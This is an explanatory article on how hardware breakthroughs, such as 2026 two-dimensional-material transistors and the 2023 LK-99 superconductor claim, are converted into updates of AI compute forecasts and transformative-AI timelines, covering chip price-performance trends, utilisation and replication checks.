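# How hardware breakthroughs are used to update forecasts of AI compute and transformative AI

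## Compute forecasts and where hardware enters them

A compute forecast estimates how much computation AI developers will be able to use in a future year. This matters because models trained with more computation have tended to be more capable, and because several forecasts of advanced AI depend on when developers will be able to afford a training run of a given size. Hardware is one input to a compute forecast, so when a laboratory announces a new material, transistor or chip, the estimate and any date based on it may change.

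In June 2026, for example, three organisations presented transistors in which the current flows through an atomically thin sheet instead of silicon. The three were imec, a nanoelectronics research centre in Belgium; ASML, which makes machines for printing chip patterns; and TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that manufactures chips for other companies. According to Semiconductor Today's *ASML, TSMC and imec present 300mm integration route for industry-ready 2D-material-based transistors* (2026), they used a 300 mm wafer to build both complementary types of transistor found in logic circuits, with 50 nanometres between neighbouring gates. About 94 percent of the devices worked, meaning that each one's largest current was more than 100,000 times its smallest. James (2026) pointed out in *Post-silicon era gets closer* that the team used standard production tools.

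Suppose a forecaster expected transformative AI in 2035 before imec and its partners reported their result. Most of the work in deciding whether to move that date to 2034 is converting the reported currents, voltages and nanometres into the operations, dollars and years used in the forecast.

### The quantities in a forecast

Karnofsky (2016), writing for the funder Open Philanthropy in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI, roughly, as AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. His colleague Muehlhauser later complained in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that most people who encounter this definition misunderstand it. Transformative AI is defined by its effect on society, whereas artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually refers to an ability,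 such as doing most of the intellectual work that people do. A forecast of AGI is therefore not necessarily a forecast of transformative AI.

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. FLOP/s is a measure of speed, the number of these operations a chip performs each second, though people often write the two terms the same way. Nvidia's H100, an accelerator (a chip built for AI work), has a peak speed close to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. Switching to 8-bit numbers typically doubles the peak (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025, *Training Compute Thresholds*), so a headline speed means little without the number format.

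Training compute is the total FLOP used to train a model. Price-performance is computation per dollar, and energy efficiency is computation per joule. Energy efficiency matters most where electricity, rather than money, limits a data centre. TechRadar's *Chinese researchers develop silicon free transistor technology* reported a claim by Peking University researchers that their transistor ran 40 percent faster than Intel's latest 3-nanometre chips on 10 percent less power. If both figures hold at once, the transistor does 1.4 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.56, times as much computation per joule.

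A quantity with a doubling time of T years grows by a factor of 2^(1/T) each year. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) estimate that the price-performance of AI accelerators doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021, which is a factor of 1.41 a year. Even if the Peking transistor's full 40 percent gain reached finished chips at no extra cost, it would be worth about one year of ordinary progress.

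Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms, which can be very large. Pilz and colleagues report that training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of about 200-fold. Two doublings of hardware price-performance account for a factor of 4. Pilz and colleagues also cite a finding that better algorithms halved the computation needed for image classification every nine months, which is a factor of about 40 over four years. Together these give a factor of 160, close to the observed fall, with hardware contributing much less than algorithms. Effective compute is less precise than a FLOP count, however, because the measured gain from an algorithm depends on the test and the size of the model.

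### Two ways to break down a training run

The basic identity has two terms:

training compute = money spent on the run × FLOP per dollar

Heim's *Transformative AI and Compute* explains that the second term can rise if chips get better at the same price or cheaper at the same speed. He later notes that the timelines model he examined represents hardware only by this term, although a real machine's performance depends on much more.

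The other breakdown counts chips instead of dollars:

training compute = chips produced × share used × speed per chip × utilisation × training time

The first two terms give the number of chips in the run. Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that the run achieves. Erben and colleagues use the same formula, but with a single term for the number of chips.

For example, Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s, and the model's size and amount of training text imply about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. *The case for fine grain monitoring of AI compute advancement* (Shafiq and Biewer, 2026) gives Meta's reported utilisation as 38 to 43 percent. At 40 percent, the cluster performs 16,384 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4, or 6.6 × 10¹⁸, operations a second, so training would take 67 days. The formula's answer is plausible, since Erben and colleagues say that leading training runs usually last two to four months.

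At an illustrative price of $2 per hour for one chip, a dollar buys half an hour, or 7.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, and the run costs about $53 million. Now suppose a new chip has twice the peak speed.

| Case | Peak FLOP/s | Utilisation | Price per chip-hour | FLOP per dollar | FLOP for $53 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old chip | 1 × 10¹⁵ | 40% | $2 | 7.2 × 10¹⁷ | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| New chip, all else equal | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 40% | $2 | 1.44 × 10¹⁸ | 7.6 × 10²⁵ |
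| New chip, often waiting for data | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 30% | $2 | 1.08 × 10¹⁸ | 5.7 × 10²⁵ |
| The same, at a higher price | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 30% | $3 | 7.2 × 10¹⁷ | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |

Because the inputs are multiplied together, modest losses in two of them can cancel a doubling in a third. A higher chip price does not necessarily mean the chip costs more to make. Prices include the seller's profit margin, and a firm with the only fast chip on the market can keep much of the gain as profit.

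The chip-counting formula makes it easier to see that chip supply can limit a training run. If factories make 2 million of the old chips a year, the Llama run occupies 0.8 percent of them. If the new chip is hard to make and only 10,000 exist after a year, a developer who bought them all and ran them at 30 percent utilisation for the same 67 days would have a training run about 8 percent smaller than the Llama run. The chip-counting and dollar formulas describe the same quantity, so a forecaster should not count the same gain in both. For example, a factory that makes more chips may also lower their price, which should be counted as a single improvement.

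Shafiq and Biewer object to forecasts that extrapolate FLOP/s. They argue that peak speed is a theoretical maximum, and that operations on different kinds of chips increasingly represent different amounts of work. They would rather model each type of chip and its bottlenecks separately. This seems right for a radically new design, where a forecaster would do better to ask how long the chip takes to train a given model and work backwards. Their objection matters less for the next few years, because they expect chips of the current type to remain dominant until 2028 and think that extrapolating to that date may not introduce large errors.

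### From material to training run

A gain from a new material passes through the transistor, the circuit, the chip, the package and the data centre before it reaches a training run, and it can shrink at each step.

Materials scientists measure properties such as how easily electrons move through a substance. To make a transistor, engineers must add an insulating layer, a gate and metal contacts, which can spoil the property that made the material attractive. In molybdenum disulphide, one of the materials in the imec devices, defects where the insulator meets the sheet impede electrons, according to *Araştırmacılar, 2D yarı iletkenlerde önemli bir darboğazı aşmayı başardı*, an article on the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber. A Taiwanese team working with TSMC reduced the problem by first growing a layer of alumina 0.42 nanometres thick. Gouri Sankar Kar of imec told Semiconductor Today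 that earlier devices usually had large contacts to keep electrical resistance low, which stopped engineers from packing them closely. Many of the good laboratory results therefore came from transistors too big for a modern chip.

Some impressive multiples at this layer are unrelated to computing speed. In April 2026 the Syrian news agency SANA relayed a report that Chinese researchers had found a way to produce wafer-sized films of two-dimensional material about a thousand times faster (*تقنية صينية جديدة تسرّع إنتاج الرقائق وتخفض استهلاك الطاقة*). That could help with manufacturing some day, but it doesn't increase a chip's FLOP/s.

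A transistor is a switch in which the voltage on a gate controls the current between two terminals, the source and the drain, as Live Science's *China's '2D' chip could soon be used to make silicon-free chips* explains. A circuit is a group of transistors wired together to perform some function. The simplest is the inverter, which turns a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1. The Vietnamese site Kiến Thức, in *Vật liệu bán dẫn hai chiều dùng cho transistor xếp chồng*, reported inverters made from two-dimensional materials that draw less than a trillionth of a watt of static power, the power a circuit uses while nothing is switching. A chip in a training run switches constantly and also spends energy moving data, so its electricity use can't be estimated from this figure. *A complementary two-dimensional material-based one instruction set computer* describes a larger circuit, a complete computer built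 from such transistors, though it has only one type of instruction. Faster transistors are useful only if the wires carry signals quickly enough. The material in SciTechDaily's *Stanford Scientists Discover a Material That Could Revolutionize Computer Chips* (2026) is for these wires, not the transistors.

A chip's speed depends on its transistors and on how the designer uses them in circuits for calculating, storing data and moving it around. According to Heim, speed and energy efficiency in ordinary processors kept pace with transistor counts until about 2005, after which speed fell behind. Conversely, AI developers gained a great deal without any new material by moving from general-purpose processors to graphics chips, which do many calculations in parallel. Heim summarises a rough breakdown by Ajeya Cotra, whose biological anchors model (2020) forecasts AI timelines, of how FLOP per dollar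 might improve 144-fold in about 20 years. More efficient transistors contribute a factor of 3, chip designs suited to AI a factor of 6, and cheaper ways of making and selling chips the remaining factor of 8. These were guesses, but they show how a forecaster can expect large hardware gains while attributing only a small part of them to better transistors.

The package holds the processor and connects it to its memory and to the outside world. Faster circuits help little if data still arrives at the old rate. Packaging also affects how many accelerators can be made. Shafiq and Biewer call the packaging of high-end AI chips a persistent production bottleneck, so a better transistor may not increase the number of finished accelerators.

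The cost of a data centre includes networking, cooling and a power supply as well as thousands of packaged chips. If accelerators make up half the cost, halving their price lowers the total by only a quarter. If electricity is the limit, a chip that is twice as fast but draws twice the power adds nothing to the computation the site can do. Hardware failures also become more frequent as the number of chips grows. Erben and colleagues say that with 100,000 chips, some piece of hardware fails about every 30 minutes.

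The training run is the top level, one long job spread across many chips. Parts of the calculation must happen in sequence, and chips spend time waiting for data or for each other. Erben and colleagues give a typical utilisation of 20 to 60 percent for language models. A developer who went from the bottom of that range to the top would triple training compute without buying more chips, a larger gain than even the nominal improvement in most transistor announcements. The gain increases training compute only if the developer uses it for training, since the same chips could serve customers instead.

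### The order of the steps

The imec result has so far reached the second of these layers. A forecaster who wants to know what it is worth can take the questions in this order:

1. Baseline: write down the rate of hardware improvement that the forecast already assumes. It may include new transistors of just this kind.
2. Reality check: find out whether the result is genuine and what exactly the laboratory measured.
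3. System gain: convert the laboratory figure into FLOP per dollar or FLOP per joule for a complete AI system.
4. Production lag: estimate the years between the demonstration and mass production.
5. One-off or lasting: decide whether the result raises performance once, speeds up the yearly rate of improvement, or lifts the ceiling at which improvement would have stopped.
6. Date: put the changed hardware path into the forecast and see how far the expected arrival of transformative AI moves.
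7. Scoring: record the prediction, and compare it later with what happened.

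## Setting the hardware trend before the news

A forecast already assumes some rate of hardware improvement, and an error in that baseline carries over into the update, because a chip far above a slow trend may be right on a faster one. Published estimates of how long AI chips take to double in speed range from about 1.3 to 2.3 years, mostly because researchers measured different things and included different chips. Estimates for price-performance also depend on the years covered and the type of price used.

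### Fitting the line

If hardware improves by the same percentage every year, its performance plotted against time is a curve that gets steeper, but the logarithm of its performance is a straight line. The forecaster takes the logarithm of each chip's performance and fits a line to the results:

ln(performance) = a + b × year

The slope b gives the yearly growth rate, which is eᵇ − 1, and the doubling time, which is 0.693 ÷ b.

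Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, did this for 102 data-centre GPUs that Nvidia released between 2007 and 2025. For speed with 16-bit numbers, b is about 0.484, which means growth of 62.3 percent a year and a doubling time of 1.43 years.

Comparing only the first chip with the last makes the estimated growth rate depend entirely on those two chips. Nvidia's top GPU was rated at about 171 watts in 2007 and 1,100 watts in 2025, an increase of 10.9 percent a year. Del Sozzo and colleagues fitted a line through the top chips of all the years and got 8.6 percent.

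The fit also gives a margin of error. The doubling time varies with 1/b, so the same error in the slope matters more when the trend is slow. If the slope has a standard error of 0.03, a doubling time of 1.43 years is uncertain by about a month, and a doubling time of four years by about eight months. This margin covers only the scatter of the chips around the line. Errors from choosing the wrong chips or measuring the wrong thing are not included, and they often matter more.

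### How the choices change the answer

Chips' processing speed has improved much faster than their memory. In the Nvidia data, 16-bit speed doubled every 1.43 years, while memory capacity took 3.3 years to double and memory bandwidth (the rate at which data moves between the memory and the processor) took 3.4. The number of operations a chip can do for each byte it fetches therefore grew by 32.5 percent a year, or about 17-fold in a decade. A forecast based on speed alone will overstate progress on any task limited mainly by memory bandwidth.

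Prices also rose, by 14.8 percent a year, so 16-bit speed per dollar grew by only 40.8 percent a year, doubling every 2.0 years. A forecaster who multiplies spending by FLOP per dollar needs this slower rate, while one who expects electricity to be the limit needs the growth rate of FLOP per joule.

A trend in chip speed has to use the same number format throughout. Del Sozzo and colleagues criticise "Huang's law", a popular claim about the pace of Nvidia's progress, because it compares 16-bit speeds on older chips with 4-bit speeds on newer ones. They say this gives a rate of progress nearly double their own estimate.

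The 'price-performance trend depends on which chips are included. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI and computing, fitted trends to two groups of GPUs. FLOP/s per dollar doubled every 2.95 years for the top GPUs at any given time, and every 2.07 years for the models that machine-learning researchers typically used. Over ten years, these rates give 10-fold and 28-fold improvements respectively.

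Performance per dollar grew 2 to 3 percentage points a year more slowly for Nvidia's top GPU of each year than for its data-centre range as a whole. This is because the top GPUs gained 16-bit speed faster (68.7 percent a year against 62.3), but their prices rose faster still (22.7 percent against 14.8).

The measured trend depends on the years it covers. A long period averages over many generations of chips but may include conditions that no longer hold, while a short period is more current but can depend on one or two products. When Epoch AI introduced its hardware database, it reported that leading chips became 30 percent more cost-effective each year. Its newer estimate, for the beginning of 2023 to the end of 2025, is 49 percent. Those three years contain fewer than two doublings of cost-effectiveness, and Nvidia, which took most of the spending, moved from its Hopper generation to Blackwell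 during them, so it would be risky to assume 49 percent a year until 2040.

The two Epoch AI figures also differ in method. The newer one weights each chip by its share of that quarter's spending, so a cheap chip that sells poorly has little effect, and it adjusts for general inflation with the consumer price index. It measures performance by multiplying operations per second by the number of bits in the number format, so doubling a chip's speed by halving the bits doesn't count as an improvement. In another price series, Epoch AI divided the cost of a whole Nvidia server by the eight GPUs inside and adjusted for inflation with a producer price index for the data industry. The resulting price per GPU includes the networking and other equipment that a buyer needs anyway.

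Del Sozzo and colleagues did not adjust release prices for inflation. If inflation averaged 3 percent, their annual growth rate of 40.8 percent would become 45 percent in constant dollars, and the doubling time would fall from 2.0 years to just under 1.9. A forecaster can use either rate, as long as future spending is stated in the same kind of dollars.

### The main estimates

Epoch AI published its first broad study of AI accelerators in 2023. The study covered 47 GPUs and other AI chips from 2010 to 2023, according to Longterm Wiki's summary, *Trends in Machine Learning Hardware*. Memory capacity doubled about every 4 years and memory bandwidth about every 4.1 years, according to ALLPCB, an electronics site that reposted the findings.

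These numbers are now mainly of historical interest. Epoch AI's *Machine learning hardware* database has since grown to more than 180 accelerators, with specifications taken from manufacturers' datasheets. The table compares the 2023 results with later ones. The yearly rates for the 2023 study are converted from its doubling times.

| Study | What it measured | Chips and years | Growth a year | Doubling time |
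|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's 2023 study | Price-performance | 47 accelerators, 2010–2023 | 39% | 2.1 years |
| | Speed | Same | 35% | 2.3 years |
| | Energy efficiency | Same | 26% | 3 years |
| | Memory capacity | Same | 19% | 4 years |
| Epoch AI | 16-bit speed | AI chips from many makers | 36% | 2.3 years |
| Rahman for Epoch AI | Energy efficiency | Leading GPUs and TPUs | 40% | 2 years |
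| Epoch AI | Price-performance | Chips weighted by spending, 2023–2025 | 49% | 1.7 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | 16-bit speed | 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs, 2007–2025 | 62% | 1.4 years |
| | 32-bit speed | Same | 51% | 1.7 years |
| | 16-bit speed per dollar | Same | 41% | 2.0 years |

The energy row comes from Rahman's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* and applies to chips. The energy efficiency of complete systems has improved a little more slowly, rising by 34 percent a year in a study of AI supercomputers that Heffernan cites in *The 2030 Compute Landscape*.

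Some published growth rates are much higher and easy to misuse. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows by a factor of 2.5 a year. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports that total available capacity has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022. Part of the gap arises because Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* measures sales since 2024, which leaves out a surge in 2023.

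Both figures include additional chips as well as better ones. If sales of computing power grow 2.5-fold a year and a dollar buys 1.49 times as much each year, spending must be growing about 1.7-fold a year, though this is rough because the periods don't quite match. A forecaster who used 2.5 as the growth rate of FLOP per dollar and then multiplied by rising budgets would count the growth in spending twice.

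Training runs show the same thing. Heffernan reports Epoch's estimate that, for frontier models trained since 2018, the number of chips grew 1.7-fold a year, the length of the run 1.5-fold and the speed of each chip 1.4-fold. Together, these increased training compute about 3.6-fold a year. A breakthrough that permanently raised the growth in chip speed from 1.4-fold to 1.6-fold a year would be remarkable, but it would raise the growth in training compute only from 3.6-fold to 4.1-fold.

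### Why the Nvidia rates are higher

Epoch found that 16-bit speed grew by 36 percent a year, and Del Sozzo and colleagues found 62 percent. Over ten years, the first rate compounds to a 22-fold improvement and the second to a 127-fold one, so a forecaster can't simply average the two.

One reason is the sample of chips. Del Sozzo and colleagues argue that earlier studies gave too much weight to chips that few people used. Their own study covers only Nvidia's data-centre GPUs because these are by far the most common chips for AI work.

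The other reason, which seems more important, is the treatment of tensor cores, the circuits for multiplying grids of numbers that Nvidia added to its GPUs in 2017. Earlier studies put tensor-core speeds in a separate series. Del Sozzo and colleagues used a single series, with the tensor-core speed for every chip that has one. For chips from before 2016, which had no built-in 16-bit arithmetic, they used the 32-bit speed instead. Among the top chips, built-in 16-bit arithmetic and then tensor cores raised speed roughly tenfold, and the fitted line spreads that rise across all 18 years.

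If the tenfold rise was a single jump in 2017 and the chips are spread evenly over the period, the jump adds about 0.19 to the slope. Without it, growth falls from 62 percent to about 34 percent a year, close to Epoch's figure. This probably removes too much, since ordinary progress between generations must account for some of the tenfold rise. But it suggests that the difference between the two studies comes more from what is counted as the trend than from the chip data.

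The better rate depends on how the forecaster plans to account for new inventions. A forecaster who uses the 62 percent rate assumes that inventions like the tensor core will occasionally recur, and shouldn't raise the forecast when one does because it has already been counted. A forecaster who starts from 36 percent can add such an invention when it arrives.

The choice matters much less for price-performance, because Nvidia's faster chips also became more expensive. The doubling time is 2.0 years in the Nvidia data and was 2.1 years in Epoch's 2023 study.

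### Using announced chips for the next few years

When a manufacturer has already described next year's hardware, that description is a better basis for a forecast than a fitted trend line. A full chip design cycle currently takes about 18 months, according to Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, whom Shafiq and Biewer cite in their 2026 essay on monitoring AI compute. Engineers are therefore already working on most of the chips that will be on sale in two years. A forecaster can list these chips, estimate how many of each the factories will deliver, and add up their computing power.

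The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses this approach to project how much electricity a hypothetical leading AI company will need through 2028. It compares that need with total power capacity in the United States and the world. The group uses the reported and projected efficiency of the main Nvidia chips it expects companies to be running, so a chip enters the forecast when it enters service.

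A made-up example shows how this differs from a fitted line. Suppose a company uses 1 gigawatt today and wants six times as much computation in two years. If efficiency improves by 40 percent a year, it will nearly double in that time, and the company will need about 3.1 gigawatts. Now suppose the manufacturer has announced a chip that is 2.5 times as efficient as today's. Running everything on the new chip would take only 2.4 gigawatts. But if half the computation still runs on today's chips, that half takes 3 gigawatts and the other half takes 1.2, for a total of 4.2. The company needs more power than the trend implied, even though the new chip is better than the trend, because old chips stay in use.

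This method has its own weaknesses. Manufacturers announce peak speeds, and products arrive late. The method also leaves out anything that isn't on a roadmap. Shafiq and Biewer raise this last objection to the AI Futures Project's projection. They argue that a new type of accelerator that used much less power would make the estimate too high, and any policy based on it would share the error.

A laboratory result such as the imec transistors shouldn't change the part of a forecast that rests on announced chips. It can affect only the later part, where the forecaster has to go back to a fitted line, starting from the level that the last announced chips are due to reach.

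### Whether FLOP/s and bandwidth still measure progress

Shafiq and Biewer object to extrapolation largely because some chips don't work like GPUs. A GPU keeps most of its data in separate memory chips, so analysts track the bandwidth of that memory. Groq's LPU, a chip for running language models, keeps its data on the processor. A chart of external memory bandwidth would show the LPU at zero, even though it moves 150 terabytes a second internally, which Shafiq and Biewer put at roughly 15 times the figure for Nvidia's B200.

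FLOP/s has a similar problem. FuriosaAI's RNGD accelerator works with tensor contractions, a more general operation than the matrix multiplication used on GPUs. Shafiq and Biewer argue that the chip therefore gets more work per FLOP out of the data it fetches. Another company, Taalas, builds specific AI models directly into the silicon.

They add that software can raise useful output while peak speed stays the same. Nvidia's Rubin CPX platform, for example, gives the calculation-heavy part of a language model's work to one set of GPUs and the memory-heavy part to another. Faster chip design could also speed up progress. Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, said that adapting the company's library of basic circuits to a new manufacturing process used to take eight people about ten months, and that an AI tool now does it overnight on a single GPU.

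Shafiq and Biewer proposed a separate model for each type of chip, which would cover its design, its manufacture and how operators use it. They had not yet published a detailed method at the time.

Peak FLOP/s overstates what a chip achieves, but if chips always reach 40 percent of their peak, peak and achieved performance have the same doubling time. Utilisation can't rise above 100 percent, so there is a limit to how much it can increase achieved performance.

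Unusual chips matter in proportion to their share of computation. If they supply 5 percent of measured computation and FLOP/s understates them threefold, the true total is 10 percent above the measured one, or between three and four months of progress at 40 percent a year. If they supply half, the true total is double the measured one. This is presumably why Shafiq and Biewer accept that extrapolating from GPUs may be good enough until 2028. But they point to signs that the mix is changing, such as the $20 billion Nvidia paid to license Groq's technology.

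A comparison of two Nvidia GPUs gives better evidence for their complaint. *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, a blog post by the investor Wing VC, compares the H100 with the later H200, which has the same processor but more and faster memory. The H200 runs one language model up to 1.9 times as fast, although the two have the same FLOP/s.

In November 2026, *Inference Performance Index* (Li, 2026) proposed a measure that takes this into account. The index estimates how many requests from AI agents a chip can serve at once during inference, which means running a finished model rather than training it. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, in the standard task the model already holds 262,000 tokens (word fragments) in memory and processes about 1,000 new ones for each request. The result depends on memory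 and on communication between chips as well as on arithmetic.

In *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year*, Li applied the index to all the AI chips sold up to the second quarter of 2026. Total capacity for agentic inference had grown 4.6-fold in a year (90 percent interval: 4.2 to 5.1), while total peak 8-bit speed across the same chips had grown 2.6-fold. Nvidia's Blackwell chips account for half of the peak speed and about 73 percent of the inference capacity.

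So FLOP/s can be a very inaccurate measure even while GPUs dominate, and the concession about 2028 looks too generous for inference. However, the index is a single number, and Shafiq and Biewer thought a single number would no longer be enough. Because the index counts requests instead of operations, it could in principle also cover a chip like Groq's.

However, the index is a model that doesn't account for software maturity. When Epoch checked it against a real language model, Kimi K3, Nvidia's GB300 achieved about half the predicted throughput. The index rates a GB300 at eight times an H200. That ratio stays the same if both chips fall short by half, but drops to four if only the GB300 does.

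The index also shows why a forecaster shouldn't extrapolate from one good year. After the eightfold gain from H200 to GB300, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* gives an expected gain of only about 2.2-fold from GB300 to Nvidia's VR200.

For training runs, FLOP per dollar is still a reasonable measure. Training processes many tokens at once and reuses the data it fetches, so memory usually limits it less than it limits Li's standard task. A forecaster setting a baseline in late 2026 could use announced chips until 2028 and then assume that FLOP per dollar grows by about 40 percent a year, with a plausible range of 30 to 50 percent. By 2035, FLOP per dollar would be 6 times its 2028 level at the low end of that range and 17 times at the high end. Those outcomes differ by a factor of 2.7, which is larger than the 1.4-fold gain that the Peking University researchers claimed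 for their transistor.

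## Checking whether the reported breakthrough is real

After setting a baseline, a forecaster can check whether the reported effect exists. In July 2023 a small Korean team announced LK-99, a material that would have been a major breakthrough if it had worked, but it didn't. The episode is useful to forecasters because laboratories settled the question in about a month, while thousands of people were betting on the answer.

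### What the Korean team reported

A superconductor carries electric current with zero resistance, so it loses no energy as heat. It also pushes magnetic fields out of its interior (the Meissner effect). All confirmed superconductors need deep cooling, extreme pressure or both. At ordinary pressure, the best ones stop working above about 135 kelvin (−138 °C), according to *First order transition in Pb10-xCux(PO4)6O* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2023).

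On 22 July 2023, Lee, Kim and Kwon claimed in *The First Room-Temperature Ambient-Pressure Superconductor* that LK-99 superconducts at ordinary pressure up to at least 400 kelvin (127 °C). LK-99 is a lead phosphate in which copper replaces some of the lead. The team said that this swap shrinks the material by 0.48 percent and that the resulting stress makes it superconduct. A second preprint, with six authors, described the recipe in more detail. A video released on 25 July showed a piece of LK-99 with one end resting on a magnet and the other in the air.

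Physicists found problems within days. On 27 July, *Have scientists in Korea discovered the first room-temperature, ambient-pressure superconductor?* (Harris, 2023) reported that Richard Greene of the University of Maryland thought the sample might float only because it was diamagnetic. Diamagnetic materials such as graphite are weakly repelled by magnets without being superconductors. Douglas Natelson of Rice University noticed that the two preprints seemed to show the same magnetic data on completely different scales. On one scale, LK-99 was about 36 times as diamagnetic as graphite, which would have been exciting, but the numbers on the other scale were physically impossible.

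### How the claim failed

The recipe took about four days and needed little specialist equipment, so many laboratories could try it. By the end of July, Kumar, Karn and Awana (2023), in *Synthesis of possible room temperature superconductor LK-99*, had made the material and found neither levitation nor strong diamagnetism. On 1 August, however, a team at Huazhong University of Science and Technology posted a video of a tiny flake half-floating over a magnet. A group at Southeast University reported zero resistance in one sample, though only below about 110 kelvin, but its measurements showed only that the resistance had become too small for its instruments to detect.

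Guo, Li and Jia (2023), in *Ferromagnetic half levitation of LK-99-like synthetic samples*, explained the floating. Most of their samples didn't move when the team brought a magnet close, but one or two thin flakes stood up on edge, or "half-levitated". The samples were weakly ferromagnetic, the kind of magnetism found in iron. A thin ferromagnetic flake tends to align its long side with the magnetic field, so the magnet was turning the flake upright without lifting it. When the team moved the magnet sideways, it dragged the flake along, which showed that the magnet and flake were attracting each other. *Investigation into the nature behind the interesting half levitation behavior* (2023) later found that both ferromagnetic and diamagnetic materials can half-levitate.

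The drop in resistance that the Korean team reported at about 378 kelvin came from an impurity, copper sulphide. The recipe for LK-99 also produces this compound, which changes its crystal structure at around 385 kelvin. Zhu and colleagues cooled pure copper sulphide and saw its resistivity fall more than 2,000-fold, from 13.7 to 0.006 ohm-centimetres, within about four degrees. They also made LK-99 containing roughly 5 percent and 70 percent copper sulphide. The resistivity of both samples changed sharply near 370 kelvin but did not reach zero.

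Other laboratories tested LK-99 without the impurity. *The characteristics of LK-99 by Cu2S removal using ammonia solution* (2023) reported that the jump in resistance disappeared once the impurity was washed out. In *Single crystal synthesis, structure, and magnetism of Pb10-xCux(PO4)6O* (2023), Puphal, Akbar and colleagues grew crystals free of other compounds. TechCrunch's *It's official* reported in August that pure LK-99 is an insulator. By then, dozens of studies agreed that it was not a room-temperature superconductor. *Synthesis and characterisation of LK-99* (2023), by Timokhin, Chen and colleagues at the University of Manchester, also reported no sign of superconductivity.

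In November, Habamahoro, Bontke and colleagues (2023) published the most thorough check, *Replication and study of anomalies in LK-99*. They compared LK-99 made by the Korean recipe, LK-99 made without copper sulphide, and copper sulphide alone. The LK-99 made without copper sulphide showed none of the reported signals. The other two reproduced the signals near 400 kelvin, although no sample levitated.

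| Signal in the Korean reports | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| A sample half-floats over a magnet | Weak ferromagnetism in thin flakes (Guo and colleagues) |
| Very strong diamagnetism | An impossible value, larger than a perfect superconductor's (Habamahoro and colleagues) |
| Magnetism changes near 400 kelvin | Copper sulphide changes its crystal structure |
| Resistance drops near 400 kelvin | The same change, which never brings resistance to zero |
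| Voltage jumps as the current rises | The current heats the copper sulphide until it changes structure |

A few low-temperature magnetic anomalies remained. *Glassy magnetic freezing of interacting clusters in LK-99-family materials* (2026) attributes them mainly to covellite, another copper sulphide.

### What the prediction markets showed

Several forecasting sites ran questions on LK-99, with different criteria for resolving them. Polymarket's *Is the Room-Temp Superconductor real?*, a real-money market with 1,041 traders and $5 million in volume, required two independent replications by the end of 2023. Metaculus' *Will the first independent replication attempt confirm the discovery* (2023) was stricter because only the first attempt counted. Metaculus' *Will an attempted replication of LK-99 superconductivity be published before August 4* (2023) reached 52 percent and resolved yes,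 but it was only about whether someone would publish an attempt. A reader who saw only the 52 percent could have mistaken it for the chance that LK-99 worked.

On 31 July 2023, *Surely Nobody’s Going To Rig A US Election To Make A Buck*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reported a Metaculus figure of 10 percent for the first replication. The blog's *Mantic Monday 8/28/23* (2023) reported that prices peaked in the 40s on Manifold, which uses play money, and in the 40s to 50s on Polymarket and Kalshi, which use real money. One press report said a market briefly reached 60 percent after the Huazhong video. By 28 August prices had fallen to between 5 and 10 percent. Forecasters eventually gave 0.1 percent on Metaculus' *Will any peer-reviewed replication attempt before 2025 confirm the discovery* (2023). These rounded figures don't show how much the price moved after each experiment.

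In July the blog's author was encouraged that two large markets agreed to within one percentage point, but this was weak evidence of accuracy because traders could see both prices and were reading the same posts. In August the author argued that traders had foolishly followed media excitement instead of expert opinion. But a price of 45 percent on something that turns out false isn't necessarily a mistake, and the author had made money betting against LK-99. The bettors' track records are better evidence, since the biggest bets against LK-99 on Manifold came from people with strong forecasting records and the biggest bets in favour did not.

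### What people expected it to do for AI

In early August, Sam Stanwyck, a physicist who works on quantum computing at Nvidia, discussed LK-99's possible effects in The Decoder's *What LK-99 could have meant for HPC, quantum and AI*. He had not seen convincing evidence that LK-99 worked. If such a material existed, he expected its first use in computing to be in supercomputer interconnects, the links that carry data between components, and not in transistors. He said that moving data, rather than performing logic operations, uses the vast majority of a computer's power.

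Stanwyck expected more energy-efficient systems, and perhaps more of them, but no dramatic jump in available compute. He also expected these systems to take a long time to arrive, because chip fabrication, architecture and software are all specialised. IBM had cancelled one superconducting computer project in 1983.

No forecaster appears to have published a new date for transformative AI because of LK-99. Commenters on one online forum discussed whether it would speed up or slow down AI. One thought that cheap portable brain scanners, which a room-temperature superconductor might make possible, would bring AGI closer. Another hoped that a boom in other technologies would draw attention away from AI. Neither gave a number of years. Matthew Barnett, who works in AI forecasting, was among the large bettors against LK-99 on Manifold.

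### Testing a new claim

Independent replication is the most important test, but it has to test the claimed property itself. The Huazhong team and Guo and colleagues both reproduced the half-levitation, but this didn't show that the material was a superconductor, because the effect doesn't require one. The useful experiments measured resistance and magnetism directly, or removed the impurity to see whether the signals remained. Outsiders often can't repeat a chip's manufacturing process because it is secret, so a forecaster can look instead for a similar device from a second manufacturer, or for tests by customers who have bought the chip.

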